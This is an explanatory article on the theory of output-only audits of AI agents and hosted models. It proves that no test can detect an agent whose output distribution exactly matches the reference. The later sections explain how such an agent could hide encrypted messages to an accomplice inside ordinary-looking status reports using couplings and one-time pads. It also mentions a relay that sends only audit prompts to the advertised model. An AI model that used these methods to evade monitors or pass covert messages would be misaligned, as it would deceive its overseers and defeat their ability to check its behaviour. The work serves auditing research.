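# Why exact distributional equivalence defeats every output-only test of an AI agent

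## What is an output-only test of an AI agent?

An output-only test checks whether an AI system behaves as it should, using only the system's inputs and outputs. Customers run such tests to check that a hosted model is the one they pay for, and engineers run them to check that an agent (a language model that carries out tasks step by step with software tools) still works after an update. Some of these tests cost only a few cents. But if an agent's outputs have exactly the same probabilities as the outputs the tester expects, no output-only test can distinguish that agent from the expected one better than chance, however many outputs the tester collects.

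### Outputs as random draws

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). In the book's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software around the model then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If it picks "all", that word joins the text and the model computes new probabilities, in which "the" has 0.77. The chance of continuing with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole page is calculated the same way, by multiplying together the probability of each token given the text before it.

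Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, but the outputs of hosted models still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company, traces most of this variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up rounded numbers. This causes small numerical differences that can change the output. Users can't see the other requests in the batch, so they see only that the same question gets different answers.

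Suppose an agent finishes a routine job and files a status report using one of three wordings with the same meaning: A, "The job is complete"; B, "The job has finished"; or C, "The job is done". The trusted version of the agent chooses independently for each report, picking A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Since the trusted version produces all three wordings, no single report can look wrong, and only the proportions could reveal a deviating agent.

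Real agents produce longer outputs, and these depend on what happens along the way. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, describe an agent as a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations and actions. For a sequence $\tau$,

$$P(\tau) = w(x)\,p_0(o_0 \mid x)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

Here $w(x)$ is the probability of getting task $x$, and $p_0$ is the probability of the first observation. The history $h_t$ contains the task and all observations and actions up to step $t$. The agent takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, and the environment then returns the next observation with probability $E$. Two agents that face the same tasks in the same environment share every factor except $\pi$, so any difference between their distributions comes from how they choose actions.

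### The parties to a test

The reference policy is the rule that the agent ought to follow, usually a known model with fixed settings. The reference distribution is the set of probabilities that this policy gives to each possible output in each situation. For the status report, these are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The auditor runs the test and must decide whether the AI system being tested, called the agent under test, deviates from the reference policy.

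Many customers reach models through relays, which resell access to several companies' models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A relay can secretly pass requests to a cheaper model than the one it bills for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit for this that reads only the returned text. The reference policy is the advertised model as a trusted service runs it. The auditor sends five prompts 50 times each, and each prompt asks for a pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor then compares the tallies with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the trusted service. Models pick some options much more often than others, so 250 requests provide a lot of evidence. The researchers examined four advertised models in detail, checking each against itself and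 15 substitutes. For each of the four, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

The idea goes back to *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which framed the question as whether two samples of text come from the same distribution. The paper tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

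The same model can produce a mismatch like that if its settings differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers choose their own temperature, token cut-offs, repetition penalties and default instructions, usually without documenting them. Miao and colleagues found that changing such settings could trigger their audit even when the model stayed the same. The reference policy therefore has to specify both the model and its settings for "deviates" to have a definite meaning.

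For an agent doing a task, the natural reference policy is often the same agent a few days earlier. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that routes customer-support tickets. On Monday it routes 93% of them correctly. By Wednesday the provider has silently updated the underlying model, and the agent routes 71% correctly. The auditor is the company's own engineering team, and the evidence is a set of completed runs. Runs cost far more than one-word answers, and a complex run on a leading model costs 5 to 15 US dollars. By Bhardwaj's estimate, catching a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the team accepts a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged agent and a 10% chance of missing a real drop.

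The auditor gets a transcript, the full sequence of inputs and outputs from one or more interactions. For agents, the AI company Anthropic includes tool calls, intermediate results and written reasoning in the transcript, and distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. If an agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Auditors also use transcripts to study more than success rates. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reads them to find out why agents fail, and whether a model misreports its progress or omits important information.

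An output-only test is any rule that turns a transcript into a verdict. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) uses "output-only auditors" in much the same sense, for auditors that see the returned text but not the model's weights or token probabilities. The rule can be a formula, a human reader or another AI model. It can be adaptive, choosing each new input based on the answers so far, and it can make random choices of its own. It cannot use the model's weights, the time an answer took, the electricity it consumed or the sampling seed, which is the number that fixes the software's random picks. *DiFR* (2025) makes the same distinction between tests that compare distributions and checks that rely on a shared seed.

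### Error rates and distances

Let $P$ be the reference distribution over transcripts and $Q$ the distribution that the agent under test actually produces. Write $\varphi(t)$ for the probability that a test flags transcript $t$; for a test that tosses no coins this is always 0 or 1. Then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \sum_t P(t)\,\varphi(t), \qquad \text{detection rate} = \sum_t Q(t)\,\varphi(t).$$

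The false alarm rate is the probability that the test flags a faithful agent, and the detection rate is the probability that it flags a deviating one. (Zhang and colleagues use the miss probability, which is one minus the detection rate.) Neither rate is very informative alone, since a test that flags every agent detects all the deviating ones but also flags all the faithful ones. The useful measure is the gap between the two rates, which is zero for a test that does no better than chance.

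Suppose that a deviating agent overuses the third wording of the status report and picks A, B and C with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. An auditor who sees one report and flags every C has a false alarm rate of 1/4 and a detection rate of 1/2. An auditor who flags everything except A gets 1/2 and 3/4. The gap is 1/4 both times, and no other rule for judging a single report does better. This best possible gap is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

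$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_{S}\,|P(S) - Q(S)| = \tfrac12 \sum_t |P(t) - Q(t)|.$$

The event $S$ is any set of transcripts, such as "the report reads C".

The test quickly becomes more reliable as the auditor collects more reports. Over 100 independent reports, the faithful agent averages 25 Cs and the deviating agent averages 50. If the auditor flags any agent with 38 or more Cs, the chance of flagging the faithful agent is below 1%, and so is the chance of missing the deviating one.

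Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, keeps track of how such evidence builds up. In bits, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log_2 \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The logarithm measures how strongly one transcript favours $P$ over $Q$, and the sum averages this over the transcripts that $P$ produces. For the agent that overuses C, the three wordings contribute 1/2, 0 and −1/4, which add up to 1/4 of a bit per report. Relative entropy adds up over independent reports, so 100 of them give 25 bits. For agents that act in steps, Fujikawa and colleagues use the corresponding rule that the relative entropy between two agents is the sum of the relative entropies between their action choices at each step, averaged over the histories that the first agent reaches.

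This measure depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose an agent with distribution $Q$ never writes C and picks A or B with probability 1/2 each. Then $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ is half a bit, while $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is infinite, because $P$ can produce C and a single C rules out this agent. In either order, the measure is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and the same holds for total variation distance.

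The agent that never writes C also shows that a test can miss a difference that a better test would detect. An auditor who counts only the As finds exactly the expected half, so the measured gap is zero, although the total variation distance is 1/4. Practical tests have this weakness too. In Bhardwaj's experiments, plain pass/fail scoring had no power to detect changes in behaviour that a comparison of fuller summaries of the runs detected 86% of the time. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them have shifted. The distribution may still have changed, because the approvals may now go to different applicants, and an auditor who matches decisions to applications could see that. An auditor who also reads the agent's written reasoning has more evidence, and the test remains output-only because the agent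 produced that text.

Exact equivalence is a much stronger condition than passing any particular test. It holds when every transcript the auditor could obtain has the same probability under the agent as under the reference policy, so $P(t) = Q(t)$ for every such $t$. It doesn't cover transcripts that only other users could obtain. Miao and colleagues warn that a relay might recognise audit prompts and send only those to the advertised model. If it did so without error, its answers to the auditor would match the reference distribution exactly, while ordinary customers would get answers from the substitute.

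### The warden and the key

Much of the theory comes from a problem about prisoners that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can exchange messages only through the warden, who reads every message and delivers only those that look innocent. They must therefore hide the plan inside innocent-looking messages. In an output-only test, the auditor corresponds to the warden, the agent under test to the prisoner who writes, and the reference distribution to ordinary prison letters.

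Simmons had a practical reason to care. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to work out what information the other's equipment could smuggle past its inspectors. Simmons realized that it could be hidden in the extra data that proves a message genuine. His later paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that part of this data can carry a covert message without affecting the open one, though this weakens the proof that the message is authentic.

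Steganography is the study of hiding the existence of a message, whereas cryptography hides its content. The reference distribution in steganography is known as the cover distribution. In 1998 Christian Cachin defined steganographic security by relative entropy, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates his definition. A scheme is perfectly secure if the relative entropy between the distribution of ordinary texts and the distribution of texts with a hidden message is zero. For the person hiding the message, perfect security therefore means exact equivalence between the two distributions.

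A warden can also alter messages. Anderson tells of a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied asking whether father was dead or deceased. The auditor in an output-only test is passive in this respect, because they can choose the questions but can't alter the answers.

Anderson also states the usual assumption, shared with cryptography, that the warden knows the mechanism in use, so security must rest on the secret key alone. Applied to AI agents, this means the auditor knows the exact reference distribution and every method the agent might use to deviate, down to the program code. The auditor also has unlimited computing power and can therefore try every possible key. The auditor lacks only the key, the secret random information that a sender and a receiver share.

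No real auditor knows the reference distribution exactly. Miao and colleagues have to estimate it from stored answers, and the auditor in *API-TAIL* can run the advertised model but does not know the provider's settings. Assuming exact knowledge is still right for an impossibility proof, because a real auditor with the same transcripts cannot detect anything that this idealized auditor misses. The assumption is less safe for showing that a test works, since a test that depends on exact knowledge may fail when the auditor has to estimate the distribution.

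## Why can no test beat chance when the distributions match exactly?

Under exact equivalence, $Q(t) = P(t)$ for every transcript $t$ that the auditor could obtain. For a test that flags transcript $t$ with probability $\varphi(t)$, the two rates are then the same sum:

$$\text{detection rate} = \sum_t Q(t)\,\varphi(t) = \sum_t P(t)\,\varphi(t) = \text{false alarm rate}.$$

A deterministic test of a single transcript amounts to a list of transcripts to flag. Two equal distributions give any such list the same probability, so the test flags transcripts from either one at the same rate. A randomized test picks one of these lists at random, and averaging over the lists keeps the two rates equal.

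In the status-report example, a deviating agent can match the reference proportions of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for A, B and C and still act differently. An auditor who flags every B catches this agent 25% of the time and wrongly accuses the faithful agent 25% of the time. Flagging every A raises both rates to 50%. Flagging C only when a coin lands heads lowers both to 12.5%. On a plot of detection rate against false alarm rate, every possible test lands on the diagonal, which *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) calls the line of no discrimination.

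Only exact equality limits every test to chance. If the distributions differ at all, the auditor can flag the transcripts that the agent produces more often than the reference policy does. The gap between the rates at which this test flags the agent and the reference policy is the total variation distance, which is above zero. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that, for monitors of AI systems, every detector flags the two at equal rates if and only if the monitor sees equal distributions.

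### Accuracy and belief

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, runs either the faithful agent or the deviating one depending on the result, and shows the auditor the transcript. The auditor is right if they pass the faithful agent or flag the deviating one, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12(1 - \text{false alarm rate}) + \tfrac12\,\text{detection rate} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

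The largest possible gap between the rates is the total variation distance, so the best accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same result for AI evaluators, stated as the smallest possible error, $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. The distance for the agent that overuses C is 1/4, so a test that sees one report can reach at most 62.5% accuracy. When the distributions match, the distance is 0 and the best accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

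When deviating and non-deviating agents aren't equally common, a test can have high accuracy even if it can't tell them apart. If only one agent in ten deviates, an auditor who never flags any agent is right 90% of the time, and no test can be more accurate than that when the distributions match.

The auditor may want to estimate a risk instead of giving a verdict. Suppose one agent will cause harm in 10% of later cases and the other in none, but their test transcripts have exactly the same distribution. If the auditor is equally likely to be testing either agent, any estimate between 0% and 10% is off by five percentage points on average. Under Srivastava's general bound, which also covers partial matches, the average error is at least a quarter of the difference in risk, multiplied by one minus the total variation distance between the transcript distributions.

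Bayes' rule leads to the same place. The auditor starts with some odds that the agent deviates and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the transcript:

$$\text{odds after seeing } t = \text{odds before} \times \frac{Q(t)}{P(t)}.$$

An auditor who starts with a 10% chance that their suspicion is right has odds of 1 to 9. If the suspected agent is the one that overuses C, a single C doubles the odds, raising the chance to about 18%, and a single A halves them, lowering it to about 5%. If the suspected agent matches the reference distribution exactly, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every transcript, so the chance stays at 10% no matter how many reports the auditor reads.

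A clean result therefore gives no reassurance about this kind of agent. It can still be evidence that the agent isn't a clumsier one, since the test would probably have detected an agent that overuses C.

### Cachin's bound

Christian Cachin, whose definition of perfect security requires a relative entropy of zero, treated the warden's problem as a hypothesis test, as *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) recounts. Let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate and $\beta$ the miss probability, so that the detection rate is $1-\beta$. Write $P_C$ for the cover distribution and $P_S$ for the distribution of texts with a hidden message; these correspond to $P$ and $Q$ here. Cachin's bound is

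$$d(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha \log_2 \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D(P_C \,\|\, P_S).$$

The left side is the relative entropy between the test's verdicts on the faithful agent, which it flags with probability $\alpha$, and its verdicts on the deviating one, which it flags with probability $1-\beta$. If the right side is zero, the left side must be zero too. This happens only when $\alpha = 1-\beta$, so the detection rate again equals the false alarm rate.

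The bound also limits tests when the match is imperfect. An auditor who allows no false alarms has $\alpha = 0$, so the inequality becomes $\beta \ge 2^{-D}$. With one report, $D$ is a quarter of a bit for the agent that overuses C, so any such auditor misses that agent at least 84% of the time.

The bound follows from the data-processing inequality, by which no computation on transcripts can make their two distributions easier to tell apart. In the status report example, an auditor who flags C keeps only "C" or "not C" from each report, and the relative entropy between the two distributions of verdicts is about 0.19 bits. The missing 0.06 bits lie in the difference between A and B, which this auditor discarded. Among reports that aren't C, the faithful agent writes A twice as often as B, while the deviating agent writes them equally often. Relative entropy always splits into a part for the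 verdict and a part for whatever remains once the auditor has the verdict. Neither part can be negative, so the verdict's part can't exceed the total.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) prove the same inequality in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, to study gamblers who must learn which of several slot machines pays best. Their proof also covers tests that make random choices. They add a random number to the data for the test to use. The number is drawn in the same way under both hypotheses, so it adds nothing to the relative entropy.

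### Auditors who choose their questions

Real audits involve many exchanges, and a good auditor follows up on odd answers. Let $x_i$ be the auditor's $i$-th question, $y_i$ the answer and $h_{i-1}$ everything said before. The auditor chooses $x_i$ with probability $A(x_i \mid h_{i-1})$. The reference policy gives answer $y_i$ with probability $p(y_i \mid h_{i-1}, x_i)$, and the agent under test gives it with probability $q(y_i \mid h_{i-1}, x_i)$. The probability of a transcript of $n$ exchanges under the reference policy is

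$$P(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i \mid h_{i-1})\;p(y_i \mid h_{i-1}, x_i),$$

and the formula for $Q$ has $q$ in place of $p$.

Suppose $p$ and $q$ agree after every history. We prove by induction on the number of exchanges that $P$ and $Q$ agree. Before the first question, the only history is the empty one, which has probability 1 under both. Now assume that every history of $n-1$ exchanges has the same probability under $P$ as under $Q$. The auditor doesn't know which agent is answering and follows the same method with either, so each possible next question has the same probability under both. So does each possible answer, because $p$ and $q$ agree. Multiplying these probabilities gives every history of $n$ exchanges the same probability under $P$ as under $Q$. By the one-line proof, any rule the auditor applies to the finished transcript then flags both agents with equal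 probability.

For an agent with tools, the environment's factors also cancel out of the comparison, as long as the environment's replies depend only on what the transcript shows. If the agent can leave a hidden file that changes what a tool later returns, those replies may differ, and so may the transcript.

*Indistinguishability of Random Systems* (Maurer, 2002) gave this argument a general form for cryptography. Maurer defines a random system solely by the conditional distribution of each output, given all inputs so far and all earlier outputs. Two machines with the same conditional distributions are equivalent, whatever goes on inside them. Replacing one with the other inside a larger system, such as an audit, leaves the larger system's behaviour unchanged, because the joint probability of everything that happens is a product of conditional probabilities, and the swap changes none of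 them. Maurer's tester can adapt its questions, toss coins and compute without limit. When the two systems are equally likely, its best success rate is one half plus half the largest gap it can achieve with the allowed number of questions.

The definition lets each output depend on the whole history, so it covers agents with memory. Mahran's results on AI evaluation also hold for adaptive and multi-round testing, but they don't cover agents that carry state from one probe to the next.

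Lanzenberger and Maurer prove in *Coupling of Random Systems* that if two systems give the same distribution of answers to every fixed list of questions, they are also equivalent for adaptive questioners, who choose each question based on earlier answers. An auditor who wants to establish exact equality therefore doesn't have to consider adaptive questioning. Any transcript an adaptive auditor might obtain contains particular questions in a particular order, and someone could have written that list in advance. The system's contribution to the transcript's probability is the same whether the questions were chosen adaptively or fixed in advance, so if two systems' contributions differed, their answer distributions would also differ on that fixed list.

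This shortcut works only for exact equality. For example, an agent might begin by issuing a random six-digit ticket number and misbehave only if the next question quotes that number. Any fixed list of questions has one chance in a million of quoting the right number, so the agent looks almost perfect on fixed lists. An auditor who copies the number from the first answer triggers the misbehaviour every time. Near-equality on every fixed list can therefore hide an obvious difference, but exact equality rules this out because even a one-in-a-million difference would violate it.

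Letting the auditor decide when to stop doesn't help either. Suppose they read status reports until two Cs come in a row, and then flag the agent. Within 100 reports, this rule flags a matching agent about 99.5% of the time, but it flags the faithful agent just as often.

Garivier and colleagues give an exact formula for relative entropy when a system's answer depends only on the current question. For each question, multiply the expected number of times the auditor asks it by the relative entropy between the two agents' answers to it. The sum of these products is the relative entropy between the two agents' transcripts. If two agents differ by a quarter of a bit on one question and match on all others, and the auditor asks that question 40 times on average, the total is 10 bits, regardless of how the auditor decided when to ask it. The formula still holds if the auditor stops at a time that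 depends on the answers. For systems with memory, *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) shows that the step-by-step sum Fujikawa and colleagues use for agents also holds under such stopping rules. When every term is zero, the total is zero however the auditor schedules the questions.

### Why more computing power does not help

Neither rate depends on how hard the flagging rule is to compute, because the proof holds for all functions $\varphi$, including ones that would take too long to evaluate in practice. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) notes that in cryptography, the statistical distance between two distributions (another name for total variation distance) limits every distinguisher, even one with unlimited computing power.

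A cleverer detector is still a function $\varphi$, and so is a panel of human experts and AI models that votes on each transcript. An auditor could train a detector on a million transcripts correctly labeled "faithful" or "deviating", but when the distributions match, the labels are statistically independent of the texts. The detector may memorize its training examples, but if both labels are equally likely, it will be right half the time on new transcripts.

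Much of cryptography relies on a weaker condition than an exact match, one that enough computing power could defeat. Consider a program that stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits that look random. It has at most $2^{256}$ possible outputs, while there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length, so a truly random string is almost never one of them. An auditor with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost always identify the source correctly, but no real auditor can search that many seeds. Distributions like these are far apart statistically, yet they can't be distinguished in any feasible amount of time. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* reports that efficiently producible pairs of this kind exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. A breakthrough in algorithms could expose an agent protected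 in this way, but not one whose output distribution matches exactly.

### What has to match

The proof needs the distributions to be equal after every history the auditor could reach, even those the auditor will probably never reach. Srivastava studies models that behave like a safe model except on a small set of trigger inputs. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow, sold to a driver who lives in a snowy region. If each test question has probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting a trigger, $m$ independent questions all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the triggers are scattered at random, choosing questions adaptively doesn't help much, and the chance of hitting at least one trigger is still at most $m\varepsilon$. With a thousand questions and a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a trigger on each, this bound is 0.1%.

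Such a model is very hard to catch, but it doesn't satisfy exact equivalence. The same is true of an agent that misbehaves when someone types a secret 64-character password, since an auditor could type the password by luck. The chance is tiny but above zero, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply. It would apply if the trigger were something the auditor can't send, such as a request from another customer's account.

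If neither the reference policy nor the agent under test ever writes a certain sentence in a certain situation, it doesn't matter what each would have done after writing it. Maurer's definition leaves the conditional probabilities undefined after such impossible histories.

Matching the distribution of each output separately is not enough either. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, require the joint distribution of all $N$ symbols in a text to match, and contrast this with the much weaker condition that the symbols match one at a time. Suppose an agent writing status reports cycles through the wordings A, B, A, C from a random starting point. Each report is A with probability 1/2 and B or C with probability 1/4 each, the same as for the faithful agent. But this agent never uses the same wording twice in a row, while the faithful agent repeats its previous wording with probability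 3/8.

Now suppose that the auditor can start several copies of an agent from the same saved state. The reference policy makes a fresh random choice in each copy. The agent under test instead saves its random number along with everything else, so all its copies write the same thing. One copy alone looks perfect, and two copies together do not. For both of these agents, the total variation distance over a single report is zero, and it jumps as soon as the auditor has two:

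| Agent | One report (A, B, C) | Chance that two reports agree | Total variation distance over two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Fixed cycle, two reports in a row | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shared random number, one report from each of two copies | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 5/8 |

With ten copies, the faithful agent produces ten identical reports about once in a thousand attempts, while the agent with the shared random number always does.

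Lanzenberger and Maurer give an even smaller example, a system that receives one bit and returns one bit. One version tosses a fair coin in advance and returns the result whatever the input. The other also tosses a fair coin in advance, but uses it to decide whether to repeat the input or flip it. A single run cannot distinguish them, because either version returns a fair coin toss. If the auditor can rewind the system, keeping the same coin toss, and send the other bit, the first version always repeats its answer and the second always changes it, so one rewind is enough to tell them apart with certainty.

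Whether an agent meets the condition therefore depends on what the auditor can do. The transcript includes everything the auditor can collect: repeated runs, runs after a reset, parallel copies, and records shared by colleagues. The joint distribution of all of it has to match. The total relative entropy matters, not the average per output. Wang and Moulin criticise Cachin's definition for long sequences, which calls a scheme perfectly secure if the relative entropy per symbol tends to zero. The total can still grow without limit. If it grows like the square root of the length, a million symbols carry 1,000 bits of evidence, or a thousandth of a bit each.

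### Adding evidence from outside the outputs

The proof covers only the evidence in the transcript. Let $Y$ be the transcript and $E$ some further evidence, such as the time each answer took. The split used above for verdicts is an instance of the chain rule for relative entropy, which *Second Order Methods for Bandit Optimization and Control* (2024) states for any two random variables. Here it reads

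$$D(Y,E) = D(Y) + D(E \mid Y),$$

where $D(Y)$ is short for the relative entropy between the faithful and the deviating agent's distributions of $Y$. The last term is the relative entropy between their distributions of $E$ once the auditor has seen $Y$, averaged over the transcripts that the faithful agent produces. When the outputs match exactly, $D(Y) = 0$, and whatever power the auditor has left lies in $D(E \mid Y)$.

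Suppose an agent's wording matches the faithful agent's perfectly, but it takes more than two seconds on half of its reports, while the faithful agent takes that long on a tenth, whatever the wording. An auditor who notes only whether each report was slow gains about 0.53 bits per report, twice what the auditor learned from the wording of the agent that overused C.

Evidence that the auditor could have computed from the transcript adds nothing. A report's word count or another model's opinion of it may be useful in practice, but each has the same distribution for both agents given $Y$, so $D(E \mid Y) = 0$. Mahran applies a similar idea to explanations, arguing that asking a model to explain itself in the text stream it already controls adds no independent channel, whereas a log the model cannot write to does.

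The new evidence doesn't have to look suspicious by itself. Suppose the deviating agent picks its wording using a secret number drawn uniformly from 1 to 4, writing A for 1 or 2, B for 3 and C for 4. Its reports have the right proportions, so an auditor can't distinguish it from the faithful agent using either the report or the number alone. But if the auditor compares the two, they always match. The faithful agent chooses its wording without access to the number, so its reports match only three times in eight on average.

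## How can an agent differ if its outputs match exactly?

The reference distribution fixes how often each output appears, but not what determines the agent's choice of output. An agent can therefore match the distribution while using a secret number to pick its wording. If it uses an encrypted message instead of the number, anyone with the key can recover that message from its ordinary-looking reports.

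### Coin tosses and Bible verses

The simplest scheme of this kind works when the ordinary messages are random strings of bits. It relies on the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) traces this case to Cachin.

Suppose the warden lets the two prisoners exchange the results of four coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s. Before their arrest they agreed on a secret key, 0110, which they also got by tossing coins. To send the message 1011, the first prisoner compares it with the key position by position, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101. The second prisoner compares 1101 with the key in the same way and gets 1011 back.

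The warden sees only 1101. Whatever the message is, exactly one of the 16 possible keys turns it into 1101, so that string appears with probability 1/16, as it would if the prisoners were really tossing coins. This holds even if the warden has guessed the message and knows the method. It fails if the prisoners reuse the key, because the same message would then produce the same string both times, and real coin tosses rarely repeat like that.

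Most wardens would not let prisoners exchange random digits, but Wang and Moulin describe another of Cachin's schemes that works with ordinary texts. The sender and receiver agree on a hash function, which turns any text into a short number. The sender then searches through innocent texts until one produces the number they want to send.

Suppose the warden expects the prisoners to send each other one Bible verse a day, picked at random from a list. The prisoners divide the list into two halves with equal total probability, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To send a bit, the sender encrypts it with an unused random bit from the key, then draws verses at random until one comes from the half that stands for the encrypted bit. Since the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each half is used half the time, and the verses within it keep their usual relative probabilities. Each verse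 therefore has exactly its ordinary probability, so the warden learns nothing even if they know how the prisoners divided the list.

The scheme needs the encryption because a prisoner who usually answered no to yes-or-no questions would otherwise send verses from one half too often. The number of draws also grows quickly with the number of bits in each text. Sending one bit takes two draws on average, but packing 20 bits into one text would take about a million, which is why Wang and Moulin consider the scheme infeasible for large sets of messages.

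### A message in the status reports

Unlike the options in coin tosses and evenly divided lists, the three wordings of the status report are not equally likely, but they can still carry a message. Suppose the agent under test has two bits to pass to an accomplice who shares its key. After encryption, the two bits are 00, 01, 10 or 11, with probability 1/4 each. The agent writes A for 00 or 01, B for 10 and C for 11. The three wordings therefore keep their probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

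An accomplice who reads B or C knows both encrypted bits and can decrypt them. An accomplice who reads A knows only that the first encrypted bit was 0, and can decrypt only that bit. Half of the reports reveal two bits and half reveal one, so the accomplice learns an average of 1.5 bits per report, or about 150 bits over 100 reports. An auditor learns nothing from the same 100 reports, though that many would almost certainly have been enough to catch the agent that overuses C.

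The table compares this agent with a faithful one that ignores the encrypted message. Each entry is the probability that a particular message and a particular wording occur together.

| Encrypted message | Faithful: A | Faithful: B | Faithful: C | Deviating: A | Deviating: B | Deviating: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
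| 10 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The auditor sees only the bottom row, which is the same for both agents.

Mathematicians call a joint distribution like either half of this table a coupling: it links two variables while leaving the distribution of each one unchanged. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a way of encoding messages is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling of the encrypted message and the ordinary text. The proof is short. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability of the encrypted message $x$, and let $f(s \mid x)$ be the probability that the sender writes text $s$ to convey it. Together these give a joint distribution

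$$\gamma(x,s) = \mu(x)\,f(s \mid x).$$

Summing $\gamma$ over all texts $s$ always gives $\mu(x)$. Summing it over all messages $x$ gives the probability that the warden sees $s$. Perfect security requires this probability to equal the reference probability $P(s)$ for every $s$, which is the only other condition for $\gamma$ to be a coupling.

The theorem covers every perfectly secure scheme, including those not yet invented. But to build a coupling, the sender needs the exact reference distribution, which is hard to obtain for a real language model.

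### How much can the outputs carry?

Many couplings are usually possible, and some carry more information than others. The amount depends on entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a variable is:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s P(s)\log_2 P(s).$$

For the status report this is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The information that the text $S$ gives about the encrypted message $X$ is their mutual information,

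$$I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) - H(X,S),$$

where $H(X,S)$ is the entropy of the pair. The two-bit message has an entropy of 2 bits. For the faithful agent, the pair has an entropy of 3.5 bits, so the information is 2 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 0. For the deviating agent, the pair has an entropy of only 2 bits, because the message determines the report. The information is therefore 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits, as before.

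The second theorem of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues follows from this formula. Encryption fixes $H(X)$, and perfect security fixes $H(S)$ at the entropy of ordinary texts. The sender can change only $H(X,S)$, so a perfectly secure scheme carries the most information if and only if it uses a minimum entropy coupling, which makes $H(X,S)$ as small as possible.

*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes that the highest-entropy coupling is easy to find, since it makes the two variables independent, as the faithful agent does. Finding the lowest-entropy coupling is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases efficiently. This doesn't help the auditor, because the sender can use an approximation. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, one fast approximation always comes within about 0.53 bits of the minimum. Its output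 is still a coupling, so the sender stays perfectly hidden and loses only a little capacity.

No coupling can carry more than the entropy of the output. The entropy of a pair is at least as large as that of either member, so the formula gives

$$I(X;S) \le \min\big(H(X),\,H(S)\big).$$

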